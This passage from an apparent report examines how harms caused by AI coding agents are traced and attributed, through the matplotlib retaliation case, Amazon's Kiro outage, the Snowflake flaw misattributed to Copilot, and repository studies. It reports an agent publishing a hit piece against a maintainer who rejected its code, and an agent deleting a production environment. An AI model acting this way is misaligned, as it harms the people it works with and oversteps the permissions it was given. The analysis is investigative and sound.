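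The public record shows what was done more clearly here than in any of the deletion cases. The proposal, the rejection and the account's comments were on GitHub, and the attack, about 1,100 words long, was on a public blog under the name MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. He could show they were false because his real words were online.

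#### Was a human writing?

The account's activity gave the first real evidence about who or what was behind it. Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed Shambaugh how to extract the data from GitHub, and Shambaugh published a fuller set on The Shamblog. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period.

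Hardly anyone works like that, so software was almost certainly running the account. Shambaugh goes further and calls the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The data do not quite support that, because a person could have sent the agent an instruction at any point in the 59 hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. He accepts in the same post that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack. He also looked for clues in the hours when the account was most active, but the agent was often replying to other people, so those hours probably reflected when American users were awake.

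The agent's own comments did not make clear who operated it. In one, it wrote that its operator had told it after the incident to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. But it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to rely much on this account.

#### An operator comes forward

Shambaugh asked whoever was running the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He suggested that the person prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the account could do both. The test would not reveal the person's name or what they had told the agent to do.

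About six days after the attack, someone came forward as the operator and published a statement on the agent's blog. In the next post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh treats this as showing that the author could upload to the blog, which is about all the operator could prove. Shambaugh calls the person "anonymous and unverifiable" and notes that the rest of the statement may be invented.

According to the statement, the agent was an OpenClaw installation on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own accounts. The operator had set it up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said only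 "you should act more professional" once the complaints came in. The Decoder reports that the operator also apologised to Shambaugh, who found the apology half-hearted.

In the statement, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not", but nobody can check this without the messages.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when right, to call things out, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. It didn't mention retaliation, and Shambaugh was struck by how tame it was.

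He could not tell who had written the file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Some lines have spelling mistakes and sound human, while others read like AI text. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack looks like a foreseeable result of careless instructions. If the agent added them over many sessions, the operator is more at fault for failing to monitor it. The agent had posted a nearly identical copy of the file on its blog, without the last few lines, but this is weak confirmation because the operator had access to the blog and controlled the machine.

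Shambaugh put rough odds on three explanations:

- *The agent wrote and published the attack without direction* (75%). The research and the long posts came too fast for a human, and included obvious factual errors. The agent's posts also used straight apostrophes where the operator's statement had curly ones, which suggests that the operator had written the statement in a word processor. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit a troll.
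- *The operator ordered or approved it* (20%). The operator could have sent messages throughout, waited six days to come forward and stayed anonymous. Someone had also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks this was probably an opportunist.
- *A human wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent* (5%). Nobody had seen an attack like this before, and an early study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

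These judgments come from one person, the victim, but he gives the evidence both for and against his favoured explanation. Most of his evidence helps distinguish an agent from a human typist, and much less of it helps show whether the agent acted alone or followed a brief instruction. The case that it acted alone rests largely on the operator's word and on guesses about motive.

#### Records that no longer exist

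A version history of SOUL.md would have shown when each line appeared, and the OpenClaw session logs would have shown whether an order preceded the attack. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the rented server. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online to preserve at least the public part of the record.

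The model providers may have had copies of the prompts. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so each would have had only some of them. Any provider that kept prompts for only 30 days would have deleted its copies by mid-March.

Shambaugh's claim that such an agent left "zero traceability" seems too strong, as does AI Investigations' description of this as the reference case for "structurally impossible" attribution. Somebody rented a server, opened a GitHub account and got access to several companies' models, and each of those steps usually leaves a record of an email address, a payment or a network address. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. A court might well have been able to identify the operator, at least for a while, but it would have had much more trouble finding out what the operator had told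 the agent.

### The AWS outage and Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour outage two months earlier at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary, the report cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The operator has been known from the start and almost certainly has the relevant records.

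An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the outage had happened and affected one service, used for managing costs. In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the disruption had affected one of its 39 regions, that no customer had asked about it, and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. It did not address whether Kiro had deleted the environment. In an earlier statement that Gizmodo quotes from the Financial Times, Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", which acknowledges that they were involved.

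Both accounts may be true. A role with too many permissions explains why the deletion was possible, but not why it was attempted. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the permissions are a contextual factor and the choice to delete is a cognitive error, and an incident can have both. Amazon's comparison with a manual action helps its case only if an engineer with the same permissions would have been about as likely to delete the environment. Gizmodo grants that a human could have made the error, but points out that no human made it in this case.

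Kiro's session log would probably settle much of the dispute. It should show what the engineers asked for, whether Kiro announced the deletion beforehand, and whether anyone approved it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention, but the log could show whether they chose to or didn't know they needed to step in. According to The Decoder, Amazon posted a postmortem internally. Amazon's rebuttal describes its long-standing process for reviewing errors, but the company has not published its review of this incident. The safeguards it added afterwards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, would make sense under either account.

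The two sides also disagreed about a second incident, which The Decoder reports involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The denial was about which part of the company was affected, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that nothing had happened.

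No published record has settled the dispute, but a catalogue entry can make it look settled. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) mentions Amazon's explanation and then states that the tool's autonomous actions "were central to the events". An AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views. The entry also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", whereas the Financial Times's sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. Someone who counted incidents from the catalogue would adopt both judgments without new evidence for either.

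In March 2026 Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. Nolan writes that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassment, and the document's edit history might not show which. An investigator who obtained only the final version would not learn that anyone at Amazon had suspected AI-assisted changes.

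### Counting the disputed cases

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, try to record such uncertainty instead of hiding it. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates to arrive at 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a working source and a verbatim quotation. The registry classifies what part the AI played:

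| Part the AI played | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A human acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 |
| Someone only elicited a response from the AI | 2 | 0 |

The curators flagged 113 of the 487 records (23%) because this classification was debatable. Of those, 65 were among the 380 records classified as cases in which the agent acted, leaving 315 unflagged cases in that group. The other 48 had been classified differently. The share of cases in which the agent acted and real harm occurred ranges from 27% to 42% of all cases in which the agent acted, depending on how the flagged records are classified.

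Only 184 of the 487 records involve harm, so the 23% figure does not measure how often investigators cannot tell who acted when a deployed agent causes harm. Many of the other records describe weaknesses that researchers found and reported before anyone suffered a loss. The flag also reflects the judgment of one curator and a reviewer who could see the curator's labels, so Kumar and colleagues have no measure of how often two people working independently would agree.

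The registry can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many times people ran agents. The same 487 records could come from a million runs or from many billions. Estimating how often attribution is disputed would require a fair sample of harms, including those that nobody reported. For example, at least two of the break-ins by Anthropic's models would have been missing from any list of harms if the company had not searched its own transcripts. Harms that people wrongly blame on a human would also be missing, although these are cases where attribution failed. On the other hand, disputes over whether an AI was to blame attract reporters, which could push the share of disputed cases up.

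Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 first came from one security researcher's website. Excluding them raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and they count a campaign with thousands of victims as one record. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. They also say that their counts are not estimates of how often agents fail.

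A quotation in the registry shows only that a source made a claim, which may be wrong. The registry's record of the Replit case, for example, relies on the same public statements as every other account. For tracing, the gaps in the records matter at least as much as the flags. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard held or failed. The field for the agent's access to its tools is marked "unknown" in every record.

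## How a co-author tag blamed the wrong contributor: the Snowflake case

Most software teams record who changed what in Git, a program that stores a project's history as a chain of commits, each with a name and a date. These histories are often public, and an investigator would naturally start there when bad code causes harm. In August 2026, the security company Wiz relied on such a history when it blamed an AI tool for a dangerous flaw in a repository belonging to Snowflake, a cloud data company. Within hours, people who read the same history more closely found the flawed code in a commit under a human's name.

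### What a commit records

A commit contains a snapshot of the project's files, a link to the previous commit, a message, and the names of an author and a committer, each with a date. The author is the person who made the change, and the committer is whoever saved it in its current form. They may be different people, as when a maintainer applies a stranger's patch. Git takes both names from settings on the user's computer and doesn't check them unless the project requires signed commits.

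Git has no separate field for co-authors. By convention, a co-author appears in a line at the end of the commit message, such as "Co-authored-by: Copilot", followed by an email address. A person or a tool can add this line, and GitHub then displays the co-author beside the author. The tag applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which of the changed files the co-author worked on.

Programmers use the command `git blame` to find out where a line of code came from. For each line in a file, it shows the last commit that changed the line, with that commit's author and date. Someone who only re-indents a line therefore becomes its apparent author. The command covers only lines that still exist, so it can't show who removed a safety check.

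Suppose Maria and Tom, two engineers at the online shop, are tidying its maintenance scripts. Maria opens a pull request, GitHub's name for a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the main version. The pull request contains three commits.

| Commit | Author | Co-author tag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria | None | Corrects a date in `report.sh` |
| 2 | Tom | None | Makes line 12 of `cleanup.sh` delete all customers instead of only test accounts |
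| 3 | Maria | Copilot Autofix | Adds missing quotation marks in `backup.sh` |

If the shop adds the three commits to the main version as they are, `git blame` on line 12 of `cleanup.sh` correctly leads to commit 2 and Tom. But many teams prefer a squash merge, which combines all the commits into one to keep the main history short. GitHub normally makes the person who opened the pull request the author of the new commit and lists the other contributors in co-author tags.

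| Commit | Author | Co-author tags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Maria | Tom, Copilot Autofix | All of the above |

Now `git blame` on line 12 points to commit 4 and Maria, who never touched `cleanup.sh`. Anyone who opens commit 4 will also see Tom and Copilot Autofix, and may suspect either of them. The Copilot tag correctly records that the tool contributed to the pull request, but it doesn't show who wrote line 12. The date is misleading too. If Tom wrote the line in March and the shop merged it in December, `git blame` shows December.

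The three original commits usually remain visible on the pull request's GitHub page, but they are not part of the main history, and an ordinary download of the repository does not include them.

### The flaw

Snowflake publishes a connector that lets programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform use its service. GitHub automatically ran one of the scripts in the connector's public repository whenever anyone opened an issue (a public bug report or request). The script passed the issue's title to Jira, where Snowflake tracks its internal work.

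The older version of this script put the title in a variable, which the computer treats as text. The new version pasted the title straight into a command, between single quotation marks. An apostrophe in the title would end the quoted text early, and the computer would treat whatever followed as part of the command. A title like "Can't connect" would probably have made the script fail, but an attacker could put a command after the apostrophe. The script had a step to neutralise quotation marks, but it ran only after GitHub had inserted the title. The script also had a condition that looked like a safeguard but was always true.

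Snowflake squash-merged the change on June 18, 2026. Five days later, Red Agent, an AI agent that Wiz built to look for security flaws, found the change while examining Snowflake's repositories under the company's programme for outside researchers. Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira*, reports that the agent's first attack failed with a syntax error. It diagnosed the error, adjusted the title and within seconds received Jira credentials with read access to Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. Wiz told Snowflake, which repaired the script the same day.

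Wiz published its account on August 17. The squash commit listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" among its co-authors. Copilot is GitHub's family of AI coding tools, and Autofix is the one that suggests repairs for security flaws. In a post, Nagli labelled the new code as Copilot's change and wrote that "an AI 'autofix' commit created the very injection vector". The story was striking because a tool meant to repair flaws appeared to have created one, which another company's AI had caught.

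### What the original commits showed

Some readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, looked at the pull request's individual commits, which had been squashed into one. One of them, vultour, wrote that Copilot appeared on only one commit and that the squash had attributed all the changes to every contributor. Another replied that a human had introduced the flaw.

The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* credits the security news site The Hacker News with a fuller reading. Copilot's commit had changed a different file. The unsafe code was in a commit dated August 25, 2025, which GitHub attributes to a named Snowflake engineer. Relying on the squash commit's date would have placed the code almost ten months too late.

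Nagli conceded the point on the forum, and Wiz updated its post the same evening. The post now describes Copilot as a co-author that had checked the merged pull request without noticing the vulnerability, and says it is "unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." After an internal review, GitHub concluded that a human had written the contributions that led to the flaw, and said that Copilot Autofix had neither contributed to them nor reviewed them. The Register, which had already run the story with a headline about an AI breaking the code, issued a correction in which it said it "won't be trusting Wiz for a very long time".

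Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, then issued a statement accepting that Copilot had not written the lines that caused the vulnerability. He said that human and AI contributions were becoming harder to tell apart, and that a pull request's list of co-authors was not enough to distinguish them (ITPro, *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*).

Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub. That matters less than usual here because the commits are public and anyone could check them. In the dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent, outsiders could only compare the two sides' statements.

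Even so, vultour noticed that the public commits don't add up to the full change. The pull request as a whole removes the lines that had set up the safe variable, but the commit that introduced the unsafe command did not remove them. Somebody later merged the main version into the branch (the separate copy on which the pull request was built), and that merge did not show the lines being removed either.

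One possible explanation is that the branch, which vultour describes as more than a year old, never had those lines. If someone added the safe version to main after the branch was created, the two versions would have conflicted when the branch was updated from main, and whoever resolved the conflict might have kept the branch's version. Git would then show no removal on the branch, even though merging it would replace safe code in main with unsafe code. If this is what happened, the person who wrote the unsafe line in August 2025 may not be the person who discarded the safe one. `git blame` would not identify who discarded it, because it only covers lines that are still in the file.

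### Whether an AI tool missed the flaw

After the correction, Wiz shifted its criticism from the flaw's authorship to the failure to catch it. ITPro quotes Nagli as writing that a GitHub Advanced Security scan had analysed the final version of the pull request without flagging the problem. The Next Web contrasts this with GitHub's statement that Copilot Autofix never reviewed the code, and argues that the two "cannot both be true".

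Both could be true if the two companies mean different tools. Luttwak refers to a scan by GitHub Advanced Security, a package that includes programs for finding flaws. Autofix does a different job. Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning* explains that in the Azure DevOps version, a scanner called CodeQL first identifies a vulnerability and Autofix can then generate a repair. If GitHub's own version works in the same order and the scanner raised no alert, Autofix would have had nothing to repair. In that case, a GitHub tool missed the flaw, but Wiz's revised post was still wrong to say that Copilot had checked the code.

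News reports did not always distinguish between the tools. Poireault (2026), in *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw*, writes that the Advanced Security scan "uses" Copilot Autofix. As with Kiro, the OECD's incident monitor gives one side's account. Its AI-written summary in *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026) states that Copilot Autofix "failed to detect" the flaw. Someone searching the monitor for failures of AI tools would therefore find Copilot Autofix listed because of a claim that GitHub denies. GitHub's records of which tool ran on which version of the pull request could resolve the dispute.

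### Whether anyone else got in

For five days, anybody with a GitHub account could have stolen Snowflake's Jira credentials. Snowflake needed to know whether anyone besides Wiz had, which was more urgent than finding out who had written the code. The commit history couldn't show this, so Snowflake checked its access logs and, according to Nagli, matched every anomalous query to addresses that Wiz had used for testing. Snowflake said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access.

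Snowflake could trace the queries to Red Agent partly because Wiz had reported the flaw. The stolen credentials belonged to an account called "qa", presumably one that Snowflake used for quality assurance, so Jira would have recorded Red Agent's queries under that name. The online shop had the same problem when its database log showed the agent as the engineer. Snowflake could tell the queries apart by network address, and knew from Wiz's report whose addresses they were.

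The finding depends on how well Snowflake could recognise an anomalous query, and The Next Web points out that the logs are not public. The credentials kept working until Snowflake replaced them on June 24, a day after it repaired the script, so a thorough search would have had to cover that extra day too. Outsiders can partly check the finding, because an attacker would have had to open an issue with a strange title in a public repository, and the issue would normally stay visible unless someone removed it.

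It is harder to check how much of the break-in Red Agent did on its own. Nagli writes that the agent did everything "without human intervention", but a few paragraphs later writes "We crafted an issue title" and "Our first attempt". That wording may just be how a company talks about its own tool. The agent's session log would show whether a person had stepped in.

### A human name on the commit

The original commits show, about as well as a commit history can, that Copilot Autofix did not write the flaw. They are much weaker evidence that a human wrote it. The August 2025 commit has an engineer's name on it, but it would have the same name if the engineer had pasted in code from an AI model. Luttwak accepted in his statement that Copilot had not created the lines, which is consistent with Wiz's revised post, which left open whether some AI tool had helped.

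The lack of an AI tag on the engineer's commit doesn't show that the engineer wrote the code without AI, either. Much agent-written code has no tag. In August 2025, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor and one of the most widely used, could not yet add one automatically, so an engineer using Copilot there would have had to add it by hand. GitHub (2026) listed "AI coauthor attribution" among the new features in the editor's February 2026 release.

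GitHub's statement that a human wrote the code may well be right. GitHub could check its own records for signs of Copilot, but those records would not show whether the engineer had used another company's assistant. The engineer's session logs, if any existed, would show that. Under a 30-day limit like Claude Code's default, they would have been deleted by late September 2025, nearly eleven months before anyone outside the two companies heard about the flaw.

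For some purposes, it may not matter much whether a person or a program wrote the change. In November 2026 the journalist Zorz (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI*, asked Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president at GitHub, who is responsible when an AI-generated patch repairs one flaw and creates another. Oliveira answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that "customers decide what gets merged". On his view, Snowflake would have to answer for merging the change in either case, and the pull request shows which account approved the merge. This is a vendor's position, though, and a court might divide the blame differently. A customer suing Snowflake could also point out that GitHub had published a warning against this pattern in July 2025, a month before the engineer's commit.

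Authorship matters more to people who want to know how safe AI-written code is. A researcher counting flaws by co-author tag would have attributed this one to Copilot. Reading the original commits would have led them to attribute it to a human instead, a conclusion that is better supported but still unproven.

### Copilot tags on work without Copilot

The tag in the Snowflake case was at least accurate for the pull request, because Copilot had worked on part of it. A few months earlier, VS Code had been adding Copilot tags to commits that Copilot had not worked on.

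The feature that arrived in the February release was off at first. The Visual Studio Code (2026) release notes for version 1.118, dated April 29, say it is now on by default "for chat and agent workflows". According to the notes, the editor adds Copilot as a co-author of the commit when Copilot changes a user's files, and they name the setting that turns this off. The default seems to have covered more than the notes suggest. heise online's *WTF*, which cites Microsoft's description of the code change, reports that the setting also applied to inline completions, the short suggestions that appear while someone types. If so, a programmer who had accepted one suggested line could get the same tag as one who had let an agent write the whole program.

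Many developers were annoyed to find a product's name in their commit messages without having asked for it. The more serious problem for tracing was a detection bug. Sourav Rudra reports for the website It's FOSS that the bug added the tag even when Copilot was not in use, and that Microsoft's fix corrected this and turned the feature off by default again. Microsoft planned to include the fix in version 1.119. The Microsoft employee who had approved the new default apologised for doing so without enough scrutiny. He denied any ill intent, and said that some customers expect such labels and that many similar tools add them.

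Tags did appear on work done without AI, though nobody seems to have counted them. One example comes from 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile phone networks. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to remove a Copilot tag from one of 3GPP's commits. The person who filed it said VS Code had added the tag by accident. Readers have to take that person's word for it, because a false tag looks the same as a true one.

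This bug cannot explain the Snowflake tag, which named Copilot Autofix and came from a real contribution. But if VS Code put a false tag on one commit in a pull request, a squash merge would carry that tag over to the combined commit, where it would appear to cover every contributor's work.

An investigator who finds a Copilot tag from the spring of 2026 needs to know which version of VS Code the author was using and how they had configured it, but a commit normally records neither. The investigator needs the same information to interpret a missing tag. A missing tag means little for a commit made in VS Code before the feature existed, somewhat more for one made while the feature was on by default, and little again after Microsoft turned it off.

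Removing a false tag from a commit rewrites the project's history from that point on. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, including the message and the identifier of the commit before it. If 3GPP's engineers delete the tag, that commit and every later one will get new identifiers. Anyone who downloaded the project earlier will still have the old history, which lists Copilot as a co-author.

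## Studies of repositories: how much agent-written code can be identified

The readers who corrected Wiz had only one pull request to check, but researchers who want to know how much code agents write, or how often that code is dangerous, have to sort millions of commits automatically. They use three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Declared authorship | A commit from Devin's own GitHub account, or a co-author tag naming Claude | Agents that add no tag, or whose users turned it off |
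| Configuration files | A `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds a project's instructions for Claude Code | Which commits the agent wrote, and whether anyone used it at all |
| Statistical fingerprints | Long, structured commit messages | Agents that the detector has never seen, and text that a person has rewritten |

Tags depend on settings that users control. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code lets users replace its tag with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its tag off.

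*Between the Commits* (2026) includes figures for 205 repositories from a collection of logged agent sessions, so somebody had used an agent in every one of them. In 117 (57%), the project's whole history contained no commit attributed to an AI. Missing tags may not explain all of these cases, because some people may only have asked the agent questions or thrown its work away, and half the repositories had eight or fewer logged sessions.

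Configuration files can reveal some of the hidden users. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 for a `CLAUDE.md` file or its more general equivalent, `AGENTS.md`. It analysed the instructions of 5,998 repositories, about a quarter. But a project can keep such a file long after everyone stops using the agent. For the online shop, the file would show that engineers had planned to use an agent, which the shop already knew.

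### A census of 180 million repositories

The largest search for these traces used World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched its snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They looked for bot accounts, telltale text in commit messages, suffixes that some tools add to a programmer's name, and configuration files.

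The number of agents the researchers found depended heavily on where they looked. In the October 2025 snapshot, Claude Code's own account had made 28,154 commits. Adding commits whose messages named Claude Code raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. In December 2024, GitHub Copilot's configuration file was in 92,276 projects, but Copilot had left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Aider, a coding tool that runs in a terminal, had configuration files in only four projects, but 355 programmers had made 25,215 commits with "(aider)" after their names.

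Among projects with at least one commit attributed to an AI, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding conventional bots. These figures are minimums. Khosravani and Mockus can measure how much one method misses compared with all their methods combined, but not how much every method misses.

In a manual check of 495 detections, all 184 based on bot accounts were correct. Detections based on message text or name suffixes were less accurate, partly because some matched people named Claude. Those based on message text were correct in 75% of cases in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the later one, and those based on name suffixes in 79% and 87%.

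This check is better at showing that a tag is real than at showing who wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus judged that an agent was the main author of 139 of the 146 commits they had correctly matched by message, and that the other seven were human work with an agent's tag. They based this on the full message and a link to the project. These were enough to distinguish a Claude tag from a mention of someone called Claude, but would often not have shown whether a programmer had rewritten half the code before committing it.

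### AIDev and the names on its commits

Many studies of coding agents use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 GitHub pull requests collected by Li, Zhang and Hassan. It covers five agents from December 2024 to July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own count of commits up to the October 2025 snapshot.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
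| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

A count of pull requests shows Codex writing most agent code and Claude Code hardly any, while a count of commits shows almost nothing from Codex. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to how people use the tools. Claude Code usually commits directly, with a tag, whereas Codex's work arrives in pull requests that a squash merge then combines into one commit with no sign of the agent. The squash merge in the Snowflake case had the opposite effect because there was a tag to carry over into the combined commit.

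Even in a comparison of the same months, AIDev missed 79% of the repositories in which one study had found Claude Code by its commits. That study's own search recovered 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories.

AIDev's labels are also more reliable for some agents than for others. According to Ghaleb, a computer scientist at Trent University who has used the dataset for two studies, Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so they can be identified without relying on the text. Cursor is usually named as the committer, and AIDev recognises Codex through its integration with GitHub. Claude Code works under the programmer's account and can be identified only by its tag. All 458 Claude Code pull requests in the part of AIDev that Ghaleb used have the tag, so those from programmers who turned it off are missing from the agent data, and some may be labelled as human.

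A correctly labelled pull request can still contain commits by several authors. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2026) faced this problem because it set out to measure how advanced the Python code written by agents is, and so needed commits from the agents themselves. Claude Code and Codex credit their contributions to human developers, as AIDev's creators had reported, so the study could not tell which commits were the agents' and excluded both. It kept 591 merged pull requests, containing 1,830 commits, from Copilot, Cursor and Devin. The exclusion was sensible, but it removed the two agents that supplied about two thirds of the pull requests Ghaleb analysed.

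AIDev's human group also contains errors. Ghaleb searched its 6,618 supposedly human pull requests for explicit signs of AI, such as a tag naming a tool, and found them in 334 (5%). Temkulkiat and colleagues concluded that agents and humans write Python of broadly similar difficulty. Unlabelled agent code in the human group would make the two groups look more alike, though 5% is too little to produce that result alone.

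The distinction between people's commits and agents' matters most when researchers look for the cause of a harm. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined 4,022 of AIDev's agent pull requests for security problems. Human collaborators had introduced 67.6% of the real passwords and keys exposed in them, so an investigator who blamed the agent named on the pull request would have been wrong about two times in three. That figure depends on how well people's commits can be separated from agents', which Temkulkiat and colleagues found impossible for two of the five agents.

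### From a published vulnerability back to an agent

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts with known flaws and works backwards. SSLab is the university's Systems Software & Security Lab, and "vibe coding" is slang for letting an AI write software with little checking. According to its methods page and Georgia Tech SSLab's description of the code, the process runs as follows:

1. It collects advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability, from several databases.
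2. It finds the commit that repaired the flaw, usually through a link in the advisory.
3. It runs `git blame` on the code that the repair changed, to find the commit that introduced it.
4. If that commit is a squash merge, it fetches the original commits from GitHub.
5. It looks for an AI signature on the suspect commit, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
6. If it finds one, a language model reads the repair to work out what the flaw was, then judges whether the tagged commit caused it. In the version that the code's description covers, the model works as an agent and can make 50 tool calls in the project's history.

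Step 4 would have protected the Radar from Wiz's mistake, because the original commit with Snowflake's flaw had no AI tag.

The third step is less reliable because `git blame` has trouble with re-indented lines and missing safety checks. *Between the Commits* notes that this kind of tracing can also pick a commit that mixed several unrelated changes. The model's final review can reject a wrongly chosen commit, but according to the methods page, the model reviews only commits with an AI signature, so it won't catch cases where `git blame` skips the agent's commit and picks an untagged one.

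The dashboard shows that from May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, the Radar scanned 46,831 advisories, found a repair for 24% of them, and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code. Of those 78, 43 were high or critical severity.

#### Why the count is too low

An AI-written flaw with no tag gets no further than step 5. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the Radar's founder, Hanqing Zhao, gave the example of OpenClaw, the program behind the matplotlib attack. The project had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI, but its developers had removed most of the traces. The lab could confirm only about 20 cases, more than a quarter of its total of 74 at the time.

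Zhao estimates from projects like this that the true number is five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700. This is an educated guess, because nobody knows how many of OpenClaw's flaws an AI wrote, and the undercount would be smaller in projects that strip out fewer tags.

Zhao also warned against treating the remaining advisories as human errors. "It means we could not detect AI involvement in those cases," he told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Dividing 78 by 46,831 therefore doesn't give the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. Three quarters of the advisories had no fix to trace, and the untagged cases among the rest could have come from either AI or humans.

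Missing tags also distort comparisons between tools. Claude Code accounts for more of the Radar's cases than any other tool. Zhao attributes this mostly to Claude Code routinely signing its work, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found a similar imbalance among repairs. Of 448 advisories whose repairs directly credited an AI, 306 named Claude and 57 named Copilot. The paper warns against reading such numbers as market share. They also can't show which tool is safest.

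#### How tags can push the count up

The tags that a squash merge gathers can have the opposite effect if GitHub no longer has the original commits. Even an original commit may combine an agent's work with a person's, for example if an engineer adds a line to the agent's code and commits both under one tag. The model can identify which commit introduced the flaw, but not who wrote the line.

False tags, such as those the VS Code bug added, would be harder to catch. The model checks whether the commit caused the vulnerability, and if it did, the case counts as AI-caused even if the tag is false.

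Nobody has measured how often each error occurs. Missing tags probably make the Radar miss far more cases than gathered or false tags add, given OpenClaw and the many programmers who use an agent without leaving a trace. But the balance could shift from month to month. Infosecurity Magazine reports six AI-linked vulnerabilities for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. Agents may have been writing more dangerous code, or just more code, and programmers may also have been leaving more tags on it.

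### Recognising an agent by its style

An investigator would not need tags if each agent had a recognisable way of working. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, used 33,580 of AIDev's pull requests to train and test a program that predicts which of the five agents submitted each one. The program used 41 measurements, including the length of the description, the hour of submission and how evenly the changes were spread across files. Ghaleb trained it on four fifths of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different splits until every pull request had been used in a test.

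The program achieved an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of an agent's attributed pull requests that really were its own, with recall *R*, the share of its pull requests that the program found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

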